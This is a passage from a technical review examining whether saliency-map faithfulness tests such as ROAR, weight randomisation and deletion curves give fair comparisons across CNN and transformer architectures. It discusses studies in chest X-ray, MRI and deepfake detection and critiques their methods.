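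Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps with a filter that used neither the image nor the network. A Gaussian blur lowered the retrained accuracy, which counts as a better score, in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Differences in smoothness between methods accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing a detailed map brought its ROAR result up to Grad-CAM's level.

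Song and colleagues argue from the data processing inequality, which implies that such a filter cannot add information about the network. But a filter can make a map more accurate as a ranking without adding information, for example by averaging out noise, so the improvement after blurring could reflect either bias or a better map. The random rectangles are better evidence of bias because they contain no information about the network.

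Architectures differ in how smooth their saliency maps are, even under the same saliency method. If one network's maps are compact blobs and another's are scattered dots, ROAR and ROAD will both tend to give better scores to the blobs, regardless of which maps describe their own network better.

### Pixels with negative scores

Many explanation methods give negative scores to pixels that count as evidence against the class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it removes these last. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026) that this is why good maps can score worse than random ones.

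Suppose that pictures of huskies and wolves share a fur pattern that the network treats as evidence for "wolf". ROAR deletes the pattern from wolf pictures, where it gets a positive score, but leaves it in husky pictures, where its score is negative. After the deletion, the pattern occurs only in husky pictures, so the new network can use it to recognise huskies with certainty.

A saliency map can give negative values to pixels that support the class. If "husky" and "wolf" are the only two classes, and a patch of an image raises the score for "husky" by 1 and the score for "wolf" by 2, the probability of "husky" goes down. A saliency map of that probability will mark the patch as negative, although it contains features of a husky.

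Cai and colleagues propose several fixes. One removes pixels in order of absolute score, which also removes those with strongly negative scores. Another, keep and retrain, keeps the highest-ranked pixels, deletes the rest and treats high accuracy as a sign of a good ranking. A version that needs less computation freezes the network's inner layers and retrains only its final classifier on a tenth of the data, which also keeps the test closer to the network being explained.

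These repairs changed the rankings. Under ROAR, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random deletion on three small datasets, and Integrated Gradients ranked best of the three methods on one dataset and worst on another. Under every version that keeps the top pixels, Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three datasets. Cai and colleagues take this as confirmation because they expected it from theory. That reasoning is partly circular. The test also favours Integrated Gradients because it replaces pixels with the same baseline that the method uses to compute its map.

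*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), the extended version of the paper, adds that Hooker and colleagues compared signed maps with unsigned ones. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad never produce negative scores, so the problem doesn't affect them. The original data only partly support this explanation. When Hooker and colleagues squared the input gradient and Integrated Gradients without averaging, both rose from below the random ranking to slightly above it. The sign can therefore explain why these methods did worse than random deletion, but not why VarGrad beat it by 50 points. Compactness is a more likely reason for that.

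Cai and colleagues also compared two architectures on ImageNet. They retrained only the classifier and measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the highest-ranked pixels and one for removing the pixels with the largest absolute scores. A larger area is better, and a random ranking would score about zero. The table includes Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines.

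| Method | ResNet50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

With noise added along the path, Integrated Gradients scores practically the same on ResNet50 and Swin-T. The gap between 21.50 and 3.31 without that noise is therefore mostly a failure of the explanation method on Swin-T, not a sign that the network has no identifiable evidence. Anyone who used only the standard method would conclude that only ResNet50 can be explained.

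The researchers suggest two reasons for the failure. The gradient may stay close to saturation along most of the path from the black image to the photograph. Contributions may also cancel out, as in the function $(x_1-x_2)^2$. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are always equal, so the gradient is always zero and Integrated Gradients gives neither input any credit, although changing either one alone would change the output. Noise moves the path off the line and reveals that the output depends on both inputs. The experiment doesn't determine which explanation applies to Swin-T. It used pretrained networks without matching their accuracy, but a mismatch in accuracy is unlikely to affect one method so much and leave another untouched.

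### Replacing the learned weights

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues based the weight randomisation test on this idea. The test replaces the weights with random values layer by layer, starting at the output, and compares each new map with the original, usually by structural similarity. An explanation method scores better if the similarity falls faster.

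Integrated Gradients with a black baseline is one method that does poorly, because it multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's brightness. A bright object on a dark background can therefore remain visible in the map even if the weights are random, and a viewer may mistake its outline for evidence that the network recognised the object.

Passing the test shows little about a method, because a method can pass even when its map of the trained network is blank. Network C from the opening section has a flat output at the input in question, so its input gradient there is (0, 0). Random weights would normally produce a different gradient, so the map would change and the method would pass.

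*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) collects three criticisms of the weight randomisation test. Rescaling maps by their smallest and largest values, or discarding the sign, can change the result. Randomising from the output downwards leaves the early layers intact, so they still pass recognisable features up the network. The similarity measures favour noisy maps, because two noisy maps score as dissimilar whatever the weights are.

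Two of these criticisms concern architecture. The skip connections of a ResNet carry features past the randomised layers, so a ResNet's maps may change less than a VGG network's even when the same saliency method works equally well on both. Noisier gradients have the opposite effect, because they lower the similarity between maps after randomisation and so improve a network's score, even if the noise makes its maps less useful.

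Hedström and colleagues offer two revised tests. The smoothed version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises from the input upwards. The efficient version avoids comparing maps altogether. It computes the entropy $\xi$ of the scores in a map, a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible values, before and after randomising all the weights:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

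Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map of the randomised network. The argument is that a random network's output is less certain, so its map should be more disordered and the result should be positive. The test's weakness is that a map can change completely without becoming more disordered. If randomisation moved a compact highlighted region from a dog to the sky, the efficient test would record no change.

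Both revisions change the ranking of methods. Smoothing raised the similarity of gradient maps most, which means that noise had made them score better in the original test. It hardly affected Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU and had scored poorly in the original test. Under the efficient version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient methods. The largest gap in similarity between methods shrank slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

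To find out which test to trust, Hedström and colleagues measured how consistently each one behaved under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is ideal. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, at least one revised test scored higher than the original. The best scores were still only 0.55 to 0.74, and many of the improvements were smaller than one standard deviation. No explanation method ranked first on every network.

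### Object detectors and random networks

Object detectors locate objects as well as classify them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied randomisation tests to three detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0, using Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and smoothed versions of both. The results depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. Explanations of EfficientDet-D0 passed with few problems whichever method produced them. In a related test, which trains the network on shuffled labels, none of the methods failed on SSD with a VGG16 backbone.

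This is some of the most direct evidence that the choice of network can matter more than the explanation method. But the three detectors differ in training and accuracy as well as architecture, so the study can't identify which property made EfficientDet-D0 easier to explain. The comparison also relies on structural similarity, which has the biases towards noise that Hedström and colleagues describe.

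*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter use of random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study from 2009, in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. According to the paper, methods for interpreting neural networks produce similar artefacts, including plausible saliency maps for networks that have learned nothing. It recommends running the whole analysis on $B$ random networks of the same architecture and calculating

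$$\hat p = \frac{1+\#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where $T$ is the explanation's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on random network $b$. A small $\hat p$ means that random networks seldom score as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper's own experiments use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's inner layers. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer of BERT, a language model, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of what the probes found was already present in the input or remained after passing through random layers.

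This test's usefulness for saliency maps depends on the score, and it suits localisation scores well. If maps from random networks also overlap with the lesion, perhaps because maps and lesions both tend to be near the centre of the image, then overlap in the trained network is poor evidence of learning. Each architecture would get its own baseline, to account for any tendency of its layout to produce central or compact maps.

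The paper also suggests using the correlation between a map's scores and the measured effects of changing the input, which is a measure of faithfulness. The test's logic is less convincing for this measure, because a random network also responds to some pixels more than others, and a good method should describe those responses correctly. For a linear network with random weights, Integrated Gradients exactly predicts the effect of replacing any pixel with its baseline value. A method that was perfectly faithful to both the trained and the random network would score no better on the trained one, so anyone using the test would wrongly conclude that the method had found nothing.

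### Three CNNs at ninety checkpoints

Most of these studies compare fully trained networks, whose accuracies rarely match. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, followed three CNNs through training, which allows comparison at similar accuracy. They trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on 80-class subsets of ImageNet. For three subsets, they saved ten checkpoints of each network, 90 in all, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%.

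Each checkpoint's predictions were explained with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT. CRAFT breaks a late layer's features into recurring patterns, called concepts, and estimates how much each contributes to the prediction. It produces a heat map for every concept and can combine these maps into one.

As accuracy increased, CRAFT's scores rose on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, both in ROAR and in a test that removed the most important concepts. Its scores on VGG16 stayed low throughout. Göller and colleagues did not report these two scores for Grad-CAM. They instead measured its Faithfulness Correlation, which showed no consistent trend with accuracy on any of the three networks. The study therefore provides evidence about concepts in ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, but only weak evidence about saliency maps.

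The scores may have risen partly because accuracy rose. Both scores measure how much performance is lost, and a network with 10% accuracy can lose only a little. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the scores would tend to rise with accuracy even if the explanations stayed equally good. This can't explain the result for VGG16, whose accuracy also rose while its scores did not.

VGG16's low ROAR score may also be due to its fully connected layers. The standard version has three after the last convolution, while ResNet50 has one. The extra layers may help VGG16 relearn to classify images from the concepts that remain, as architecture P does in the earlier example. But VGG16 also scored low in the test without retraining, so this ability can explain at most part of its low scores.

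The sensitivity results, where lower means more stable, reverse with the explanation method.

| Network | Grad-CAM | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Highest, rises strongly with accuracy | Lowest, almost constant |
| ResNet50 | Intermediate, rises strongly | Intermediate |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Lowest, rises slightly at the end | Highest at high accuracy, rises most |

With Grad-CAM, ConvNeXt-Tiny has the most stable maps. In the skin-image study by Repetto and colleagues, however, lower contrast changed ConvNeXt's Grad-CAM maps much more than ResNet50's, so even this ordering depends on the images and the kind of disturbance. Resolution may also contribute, because for a 512-pixel image the last convolution of a standard VGG16 produces a 32 × 32 grid, while the other two networks end with 16 × 16. The finer grid holds more detail that can change, and VGG16's Grad-CAM maps also became the most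 concentrated as training progressed.

The paper's results section reports that Grad-CAM's sensitivity rose with accuracy, strongly for ResNet50 and slightly for ConvNeXt-Tiny, but the abstract says that both networks became less sensitive as training progressed. The abstract is right only as a comparison between architectures, since both networks were less sensitive than VGG16 under Grad-CAM. That comparison does not hold under CRAFT.

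The introduction and the results are also inconsistent about weight randomisation. The introduction reports improved dependence on the learned weights for the two newer designs. In the results, however, CRAFT's maps for both networks became more similar to those of randomised networks as accuracy rose, which Göller and colleagues call a deterioration. The results section is more reliable because it follows the plotted measurements. For Grad-CAM, the randomisation scores were zero or very small at every checkpoint, and Göller and colleagues conclude that these tests are unsuitable for evaluating it.

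## What has been found in medical imaging and deepfake detection?

Researchers developed most of the tests so far on photographs in which one large object determines the class. A network that detects tumours or forged faces instead classifies an image by whether it contains any sign of a tumour or forgery. This changes what a correct saliency map looks like and creates problems for the tests.

### How detection differs from recognising objects

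The target is often tiny. In a 224-pixel image, one cell of Grad-CAM's usual 7 × 7 grid covers 2% of the area, so a nodule that fills 0.5% of the image takes up a quarter of a cell. Finer maps can fit such a target, but their fine detail may lower their faithfulness scores. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) proposes a method that combines maps from several layers. On 180 medical images, it matched or beat every method it was compared with under Insertion but scored worse than most of them under Deletion. The paper attributes the Deletion result to the removal of scattered pixels when a map is finely structured, which damages these images less than removing one compact region does. The problem didn't appear on everyday photographs.

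Positive cases may also be rare, which makes accuracy a poor basis for matching networks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a disease. A network that labels every scan healthy is right 98% of the time, and so is one that finds 15 of the 20 cases and raises 15 false alarms. Only the second network uses evidence of disease that an explanation could identify. When Kowsar and colleagues extended their benchmark to medical images, they left out two collections of chest X-rays because severe class imbalance had led to degenerate predictions. It is better to match networks by AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

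A model may classify an image as healthy because it finds nothing suspicious anywhere in it. A faithful saliency map is then nearly flat, and covering part of the image can't remove the evidence, though it may add something that looks like disease. Explanation methods still tend to highlight some regions. Jia and colleagues note that attention rollout produces a varied map even for wafers without a defect pattern. If software then rescales every map to the same range, tiny differences appear as bright spots.

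Finally, the evidence may be spread across the whole picture. An image generator can leave faint traces everywhere, like the background noise that one of the X-ray diffraction networks seemed to use. If every patch carries the same evidence, the correct map is uniform and every removal order gives the same curve, so a removal test can't tell a good map from a random one. Localisation tests don't help either, because a fully generated picture has no forged region to outline. *AI-Generated Images* (2026), which examines explanations of a ResNet-50 and of vision transformers, trains its detectors on 209,000 such pictures from text-to-image generators.

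### Agreement with radiologists

Early comparisons in medicine measured localisation. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), a Stanford study, compared seven explanation methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew their own as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but all seven did significantly worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference was about a quarter lower than the benchmark radiologists' on average, and about three quarters lower for lung lesions. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes.

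The study used three CNNs (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4), but only three of the seven saliency methods ran on all of them. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally localised best. The comparison didn't hold accuracy constant or test faithfulness, so it can't show whether DenseNet121's maps were more faithful to the network. High accuracy didn't guarantee good localisation. For support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, the AUROC was about 0.97 but the overlap was only about 0.16. The researchers note that poor overlap can mean the network relies on the wrong region, the map misrepresents the region it relies on, or both. They therefore advise against using saliency maps to judge which regions a network relies on.

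In *Is our attention misplaced?* (2026), Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle trained a CNN (ResNet50) and a transformer (ViT) to separate healthy from diseased cases in chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) and mammograms (Mini-DDSM), then compared the networks' maps with radiologists' markings. All values are percentages.

| Images and network | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
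| X-rays, ResNet50 | 70.40 | 78.61 | 66.30 | 88.07 |
| X-rays, ViT | 77.40 | 61.32 | 84.83 | 94.72 |
| Mammograms, ResNet50 | 90.26 | 90.66 | 89.93 | 94.85 |
| Mammograms, ViT | 95.53 | 96.00 | 95.02 | 96.96 |

The ViT agreed more with the radiologists on both collections, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that researchers' current interest in ViTs is not misplaced. However, the ViT was also more accurate, by 7.0 and 5.3 points, and the two networks were trained differently. The ResNet kept its frozen ImageNet features and learned only a new classification layer, while the ViT first learned to reconstruct medical images and then trained further on the task. Their maps also came from different methods, occlusion with a grey square for the ResNet and attention rollout for the ViT.

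The measure of agreement is the biggest weakness. Zhu and colleagues turned each map into marked and unmarked pixels and counted the pixels on which map and radiologist agreed. If $M$ is the area the map marks, $R$ the area the radiologist marks and $N$ the number of pixels in the image, then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{|M\setminus R| + |R\setminus M|}{N}$$

Every pixel that both the map and the radiologist leave unmarked counts as agreement. If a tumour covers 3% of a mammogram, a blank map scores 97%, about the same as the ViT's average. On a healthy image the radiologist marks nothing, so the score is the share of the image that the map leaves unmarked. The sensitivities and specificities in the table imply that about two thirds of the chest X-rays were healthy, so a method that marks fewer pixels would score higher on most of them without finding any disease. The ViT missed more of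 the diseased X-rays than the ResNet did. Dividing the overlap by the combined marked area, on diseased images only, would have been far more informative.

### Can maps agree more with radiologists and be less faithful?

A saliency map can match a radiologist's judgment without being faithful to what the network used. For example, suppose a scan is divided into 100 patches, and a radiologist marks the four that show a lesion. A transformer bases its diagnosis on a printed label in the corner, but its rollout map marks the lesion, perhaps because the lesion attracts attention without affecting the class score. A CNN uses the lesion and eight patches of surrounding tissue, and its map marks those twelve. The transformer's map agrees with the radiologist on all 100 patches and the CNN's on 92, but only the CNN's map is faithful, because it marks the patches the network used.

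It is less clear whether this happens in practice. The most directly relevant study, *Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026), trained four CNNs and a ViT to classify lung CT slices as normal, benign or malignant, using 1,190 slices from 110 patients. Accuracy was 0.89 for the ViT, 0.88 for DenseNet161, 0.87 for ResNet101, 0.85 for ResNet50 and 0.83 for EfficientNetB0. The ViT and DenseNet161 are matched to within one percentage point, a difference of two or three images in a test set of about 238.

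Panboonyuen's results don't support the abstract's claim that Grad-CAM is significantly less faithful on the ViT because attention mixes information from distant parts of the image. Panboonyuen defines measures of localisation, of the fall in confidence after removal, and of consistency between seeds, but reports no scores for them. The evidence is a set of Grad-CAM maps for ten slices, and Panboonyuen's description of them favours the ViT. It says that the ViT's maps pinpointed malignant regions, while the two ResNets' were diffuse and DenseNet161's often marked the edge of the image. On one normal slice, however, the ViT's map marked the background.

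Panboonyuen suspects that DenseNet161 uses a shortcut, a feature of the images that happens to correlate with the diagnosis. The maps alone can't establish this, because DenseNet161 may really use the edges or Grad-CAM may misrepresent what it uses. Testing the network on copies of the images with the edges covered, and on copies with the lesions covered, would help to decide. A shortcut is at least possible, because the paper describes a split balanced by class and doesn't mention keeping each patient's slices together. If one patient's slices were in both the training and test sets, a network could do well by recognising anatomy it had seen in training.

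Two of the proposed measures would also need fixing before being used to compare networks. The localisation score is the share of the tumour that the map covers, so a map that covers the entire scan would score 1. The removal score is computed by darkening the image in proportion to the map, so a more diffuse map removes more of the image.

The larger medical benchmark provides no evidence that Grad-CAM is poorly suited to transformers. Kowsar and colleagues tested eleven explanation methods on a ResNet-50, a ViT, and CLIP, which is a ViT of the same design trained to match images with text. They used ten datasets of small medical images, enlarged to 224 pixels, and kept only networks with an AUROC of at least 0.80 and images that the network classified correctly. They did not otherwise match the networks' accuracy. They ranked the methods by their average over six measures, most of which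 involve removing or restoring parts of the image.

Grad-CAM ranked first overall on the ViT but only fourth on ResNet-50, where its average rank worsened from 2.67 on ImageNet to 7.78 on CT images. SmoothGrad was the best method for ResNet-50 on eye images and the worst of the eleven on the ViT. Occlusion ranked first on CLIP, which has the same architecture as the ViT but different training, so training also changed the ranking. Because these ranks compare methods within each network, they can help someone choose a method for a given network, but they don't show which network's maps are more faithful.

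Many comparisons still judge the transformer's saliency maps by eye. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria in blood cells, computed Insertion and Deletion curves for its CNNs on 100 images that every model had classified correctly. For the ViT, it instead describes a sharply concentrated Grad-CAM map and infers that the network captures fine detail. However, a network that uses much more of the cell could produce the same map.

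### Plausible maps for wrong diagnoses

Before using a system, a hospital may check whether the highlighted areas make medical sense. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, tested how far such a check can be trusted. They used chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR with boxes that at least two of three radiologists had agreed on, and computed 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for DenseNet-121, the CNN ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and the transformer Swin-B. The study mainly measured localisation. The abstract reports no accuracies and doesn't describe the networks as matched.

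Even when the diagnosis was correct, at most 15.3% of a map's total saliency fell inside the boxes. The audit also examined false positives in which the network named the wrong disease in an X-ray that did show an abnormality. The maps for these errors concentrated on the real abnormality more than chance would predict, by a pooled 9.8% (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶). A reviewer who saw such a map would find the highlighted region reasonable and might accept the wrong diagnosis.

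These maps may still be faithful. A network that mistakes one kind of shadow for another does use the shadow, so a faithful map would mark it. The finding shows that a sensible location is poor evidence of a correct diagnosis, but we can learn little from it about whether the map reflects the network.

Zain and colleagues also divided missed findings into "blind" misses, where the map does not mark the abnormality, and "attentive" misses, where it does. Attentive misses made up 51.4% of Swin-B's misses and included every missed case of cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. But the heart is large and near the centre of the image, so many kinds of map would mark it even if it were healthy. Comparing these maps with maps of healthy hearts would show whether the enlargement affected them.

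One of the checks, weight randomisation, bears on faithfulness. After randomisation, DenseNet-121's maps still correlated with the originals at 0.512, which Zain and colleagues count as a marginal failure. The correlation was 0.263 for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and −0.164 for Swin-B. DenseNet's maps therefore depend on something other than the learned weights more than the other networks' maps do, perhaps on image brightness if the baseline was black. As with the object detectors, the same method gives different results on different networks. But noisy maps can also produce low similarity, so Swin-B's lower correlation isn't enough to show that its maps are more faithful.

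*SVD-Fusion CAM* found that maps from Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM changed little after the network lost its ability to classify; their correlations with the original maps were 1.000 and 0.920. Eigen-CAM extracts the dominant pattern from a layer's features and doesn't use the class score, so damage to later layers can't affect it. If that pattern happens to follow the lesion, the map will look medically convincing whatever the network predicts.

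### Pitfalls in a breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues measured faithfulness on a single transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. It processes each scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. Its accuracy on 116 test scans was only 0.57. Results from one network can't be used to compare architectures, but they show how easily such a comparison could go wrong.

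The choice of fill for deleted image regions can erase the differences between methods. The table gives Deletion AUCs, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both weight a transformer's attention by the gradient of the class score. The last column gives results when patches are removed from the attention computation, which requires no fill.

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
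|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When patches are replaced with black, every method scores about the same as a random order, but there is reason to distrust these scores. The study weights the three classes equally, so a network that returned the same output for every masked scan would average exactly 1/3. The scores are around 0.35, which suggests that the network's output stopped depending on the scan after very few patches had turned black. The black value was ten standard deviations below the mean, darker than anything in the test scans. When patches are replaced with the darkest value in each scan instead, the methods' scores differ clearly.

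*Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports a similar problem with everyday images. Across nine fills, Deletion rankings depended too much on the fill to be reliable on either a ResNet50 or a ViT. Insertion rankings were steadier on the ResNet than on the ViT. Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking as the most principled form of removal, but in a comparison of the two architectures it works only for the ViT, since a CNN has no attention to mask.

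Grad-CAM explains a particular class, while plain attention rollout gives the same map for all classes. A test that tracks confidence in one class therefore favours class-specific methods such as Grad-CAM. Poolpol and colleagues made class-independent versions of the gradient methods by averaging their maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's Deletion AUC, where lower is better, rose from 0.336 to 0.475, compared with 0.413 for rollout. This suggests that much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from being class-specific, although the averaging may also have damaged the maps in other ways. Studies that compare Grad-CAM on a CNN with rollout on a ViT mix this difference between methods with any difference between architectures.

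Which method scores better can also depend on how much of the curve the score includes. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole Deletion curve, but over the first 30% of patches Gradient Attention Rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117 (lower is better). Under Insertion, Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and Gradient Attention Rollout 0.621 (higher is better). The 95% intervals overlap in both cases, so neither lead is reliable.

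A saliency map's appearance did not indicate how faithful it was. In the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues show, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, yet these methods' Deletion AUCs ranged from 0.336 to 0.447 under attention masking. The maps varied more between methods for a scan without a lesion, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout marked noticeably different areas despite having similar scores on the test.

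Poolpol and colleagues argue that the network's modest accuracy doesn't invalidate the study, because a saliency map should be faithful to whatever the network does. That is right as a definition of faithfulness, but it doesn't establish whether saliency methods work equally well on weak and strong networks. Deepfake research provides some evidence on this.

### Why removal tests suit deepfake detectors poorly

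In *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models*, Gowrisankar and Thing (2023) ran the usual removal tests on XceptionNet, a CNN that detects manipulated faces. The network correctly flagged 84% of one set of face swaps. The researchers then replaced the 15% of pixels that each of five explanation methods ranked highest with zeros, random values or blur. Accuracy should have fallen, but it rose above 84% for every method and every fill.

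Missingness bias is especially troublesome in deepfake detection. The detector is meant to pick up signs that a face has been tampered with, and putting holes or smudges in a face is itself tampering. Filling in the removed regions therefore adds evidence for "fake" when the test is supposed to remove evidence.

The insertion test also failed. When Gowrisankar and Thing blurred the face swaps completely, the detector classified none of them as fake, and restoring the 15% of pixels ranked highest by any of the five methods did not change this. Partial blur therefore pushed the same detector towards classifying images as fake, while complete blur pushed it towards classifying them as real. On a second dataset, Celeb-DF, it classified 74.8% of the fully blurred fakes as fake. Restoring the pixels that RISE ranked highest raised this to 97.2%, but restoring those ranked highest by SOBOL, another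 method that uses random masks, lowered it to 20.6%.

Their alternative leaves the face intact. It finds the segment of a genuine image, about 1% of the pixels, that an explanation method ranks highest. It then searches for faint noise that, when added to the same place in the matching fake, makes the detector classify the fake as real. An explanation method scores well if this lowers the detector's accuracy a lot.

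On XceptionNet, Grad-CAM did best for all three kinds of manipulation and LIME did worst. For face swaps, attacking the segment Grad-CAM picked cut accuracy from 84% to 32%, while attacking the one LIME picked cut it to 62%. On MesoNet, a smaller CNN, a different method did best for each kind of manipulation. The networks were not matched. Accuracy before the attacks ranged from 53% to 96% for MesoNet and from 84% to 99% for XceptionNet, and MesoNet had a separately trained version for each manipulation. The results also depended on image size. With 299-pixel images, the size XceptionNet was trained on, its accuracy before the attack was 94%, and attacking Grad-CAM's segment cut it only to 64.5%.

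Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, objected to using explanations of genuine images, because users want to know why the detector called an image fake and a genuine face has nothing in particular for a map to mark. They kept the attack but aimed it at the segments that matter most in the fake. Their detector, an EfficientNetV2, recognised 97.8% of one type of deepfake. Attacking the top three segments cut this to 24.5% when the segments were chosen using LIME, 45.0% with SHAP, 49.0% with SOBOL, 57.1% with Grad-CAM++ and 68.6% with RISE.

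LIME thus went from worst on XceptionNet to best on EfficientNetV2. The architecture may be responsible, but the test also changed in a way that favours LIME. The attack works on segments, and LIME ranked those same segments directly, while the other methods' maps were averaged over segments afterwards. Tsigos and colleagues used a single detector and say that nothing in the literature shows that results for one detector carry over to others.

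Neither study reports how much accuracy falls when the attacked segment is chosen at random. Without that figure, a large fall may only mean that the detector is easy to fool anywhere. As with the adversarial fill, the attack may also exploit places other than those where the detector found its evidence. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) builds adversarial changes into LIME, SHAP, SOBOL and RISE, which mostly improved their scores. Since the explanation and the test then rely on the same sort of attack, some improvement would be likely even if the maps became no more faithful.

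### Does faithfulness rise with competence?

Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, asked how the faithfulness of Grad-CAM changes with how hard an image generator's fakes are to detect. Biswas defines a detector's competence on a generator as its AUROC on that generator's fakes. The competence of the main detector, an Xception network trained on face swaps, ranged from 0.95 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

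An initial analysis with Deletion curves ranked the generators in the opposite order to every other measure. Biswas traced this to saturation. A competent detector gives fakes a probability close to 1, where the curve that converts scores into probabilities is almost flat. Suppose that removing a patch lowers the class score by 2. The probability of "fake" then falls from 0.99 to 0.93 if the score was 4.6, but from 0.60 to 0.17 if it was 0.4. The same loss of evidence looks seven times as large on the less certain detector. The competent detector's higher starting probability also enlarges the area under its Deletion curve, which makes its maps score worse.

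The replacement uses only ranks. Biswas divides each image into an 8 × 8 grid and removes one patch at a time. If $g_m$ is Grad-CAM's importance for patch $m$ and $p$ the probability of "fake", faithfulness is the rank correlation

$$\rho\big(g_m,\; p(x) - p(x_{\setminus m})\big), \qquad m = 1,\dots,64$$

Saturation therefore matters much less. The measure closely resembles the single-deletion score of Hesse and colleagues, but without their extra training on images with missing patches.

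Across 20 generators, this score had a correlation of 0.94 with the detector's competence. When the detector did well, removing the patches that Grad-CAM marked as important tended to change the output, but when it did badly, a patch's marked importance was unrelated to the effect of removing it. Biswas concludes that an incompetent detector's map looks like an explanation but doesn't explain the detector's output.

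Competence may not be the cause of this strong correlation. The detector's average starting score for "fake" correlated with competence at 0.998, so the two are practically interchangeable in these data. The detector mostly classifies images from the hardest generators as "real". If Grad-CAM always explained the class "fake", then for most of these images it explained a class the detector hadn't chosen, and its ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, may have left little to rank. Explaining whichever class the detector chose, or comparing only images with similar scores, would show whether competence or the starting score drives the correlation. The patch test may also have the problem that Gowrisankar and Thing found, which is that a missing patch can itself look like tampering. Biswas ran no weight randomisation test.

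The result also does not compare architectures. The study did not match accuracy because it set out to examine differences in competence. It includes a transformer-based detector built on CLIP but leaves it out of this test, on the grounds that it provides a single summary vector and no spatial features for Grad-CAM. Adapted versions of Grad-CAM can be used on transformers if the software gives access to the patch tokens. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) shows Grad-CAM maps from both kinds of detector and links the transformers' maps to more global image patterns, but it bases this on visual inspection and does not test it.

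Biswas's result still matters for networks of equal accuracy, because networks with the same overall score can differ greatly in competence on particular kinds of image. One detector may recognise nearly all face swaps and miss most fully synthetic faces, while another does the reverse. If faithfulness does follow competence, their saliency maps will be faithful on different images, and comparing the two detectors' average faithfulness would miss this. Researchers would need to match the detectors' accuracy on each type of fake, or in medicine on each disease.

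## How should faithfulness count when choosing an architecture?

Suppose two detectors examine the same 2,000 scans, 100 of which show a disease. Detector A misses 20 diseased scans and raises 80 false alarms, while detector B misses 60 and raises 40. Each makes 100 errors, so both are 95% accurate, but A finds 80% of the diseased scans and B finds only 40%. If a missed case is worse than a false alarm, A is the better detector, even if B has better saliency maps.

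A and B might be the same network with two different alarm thresholds. A saliency map of the class score doesn't depend on the threshold, so their maps would be identical. A fairer comparison sets the thresholds so that both detectors raise the same number of false alarms, then counts the cases each one finds.

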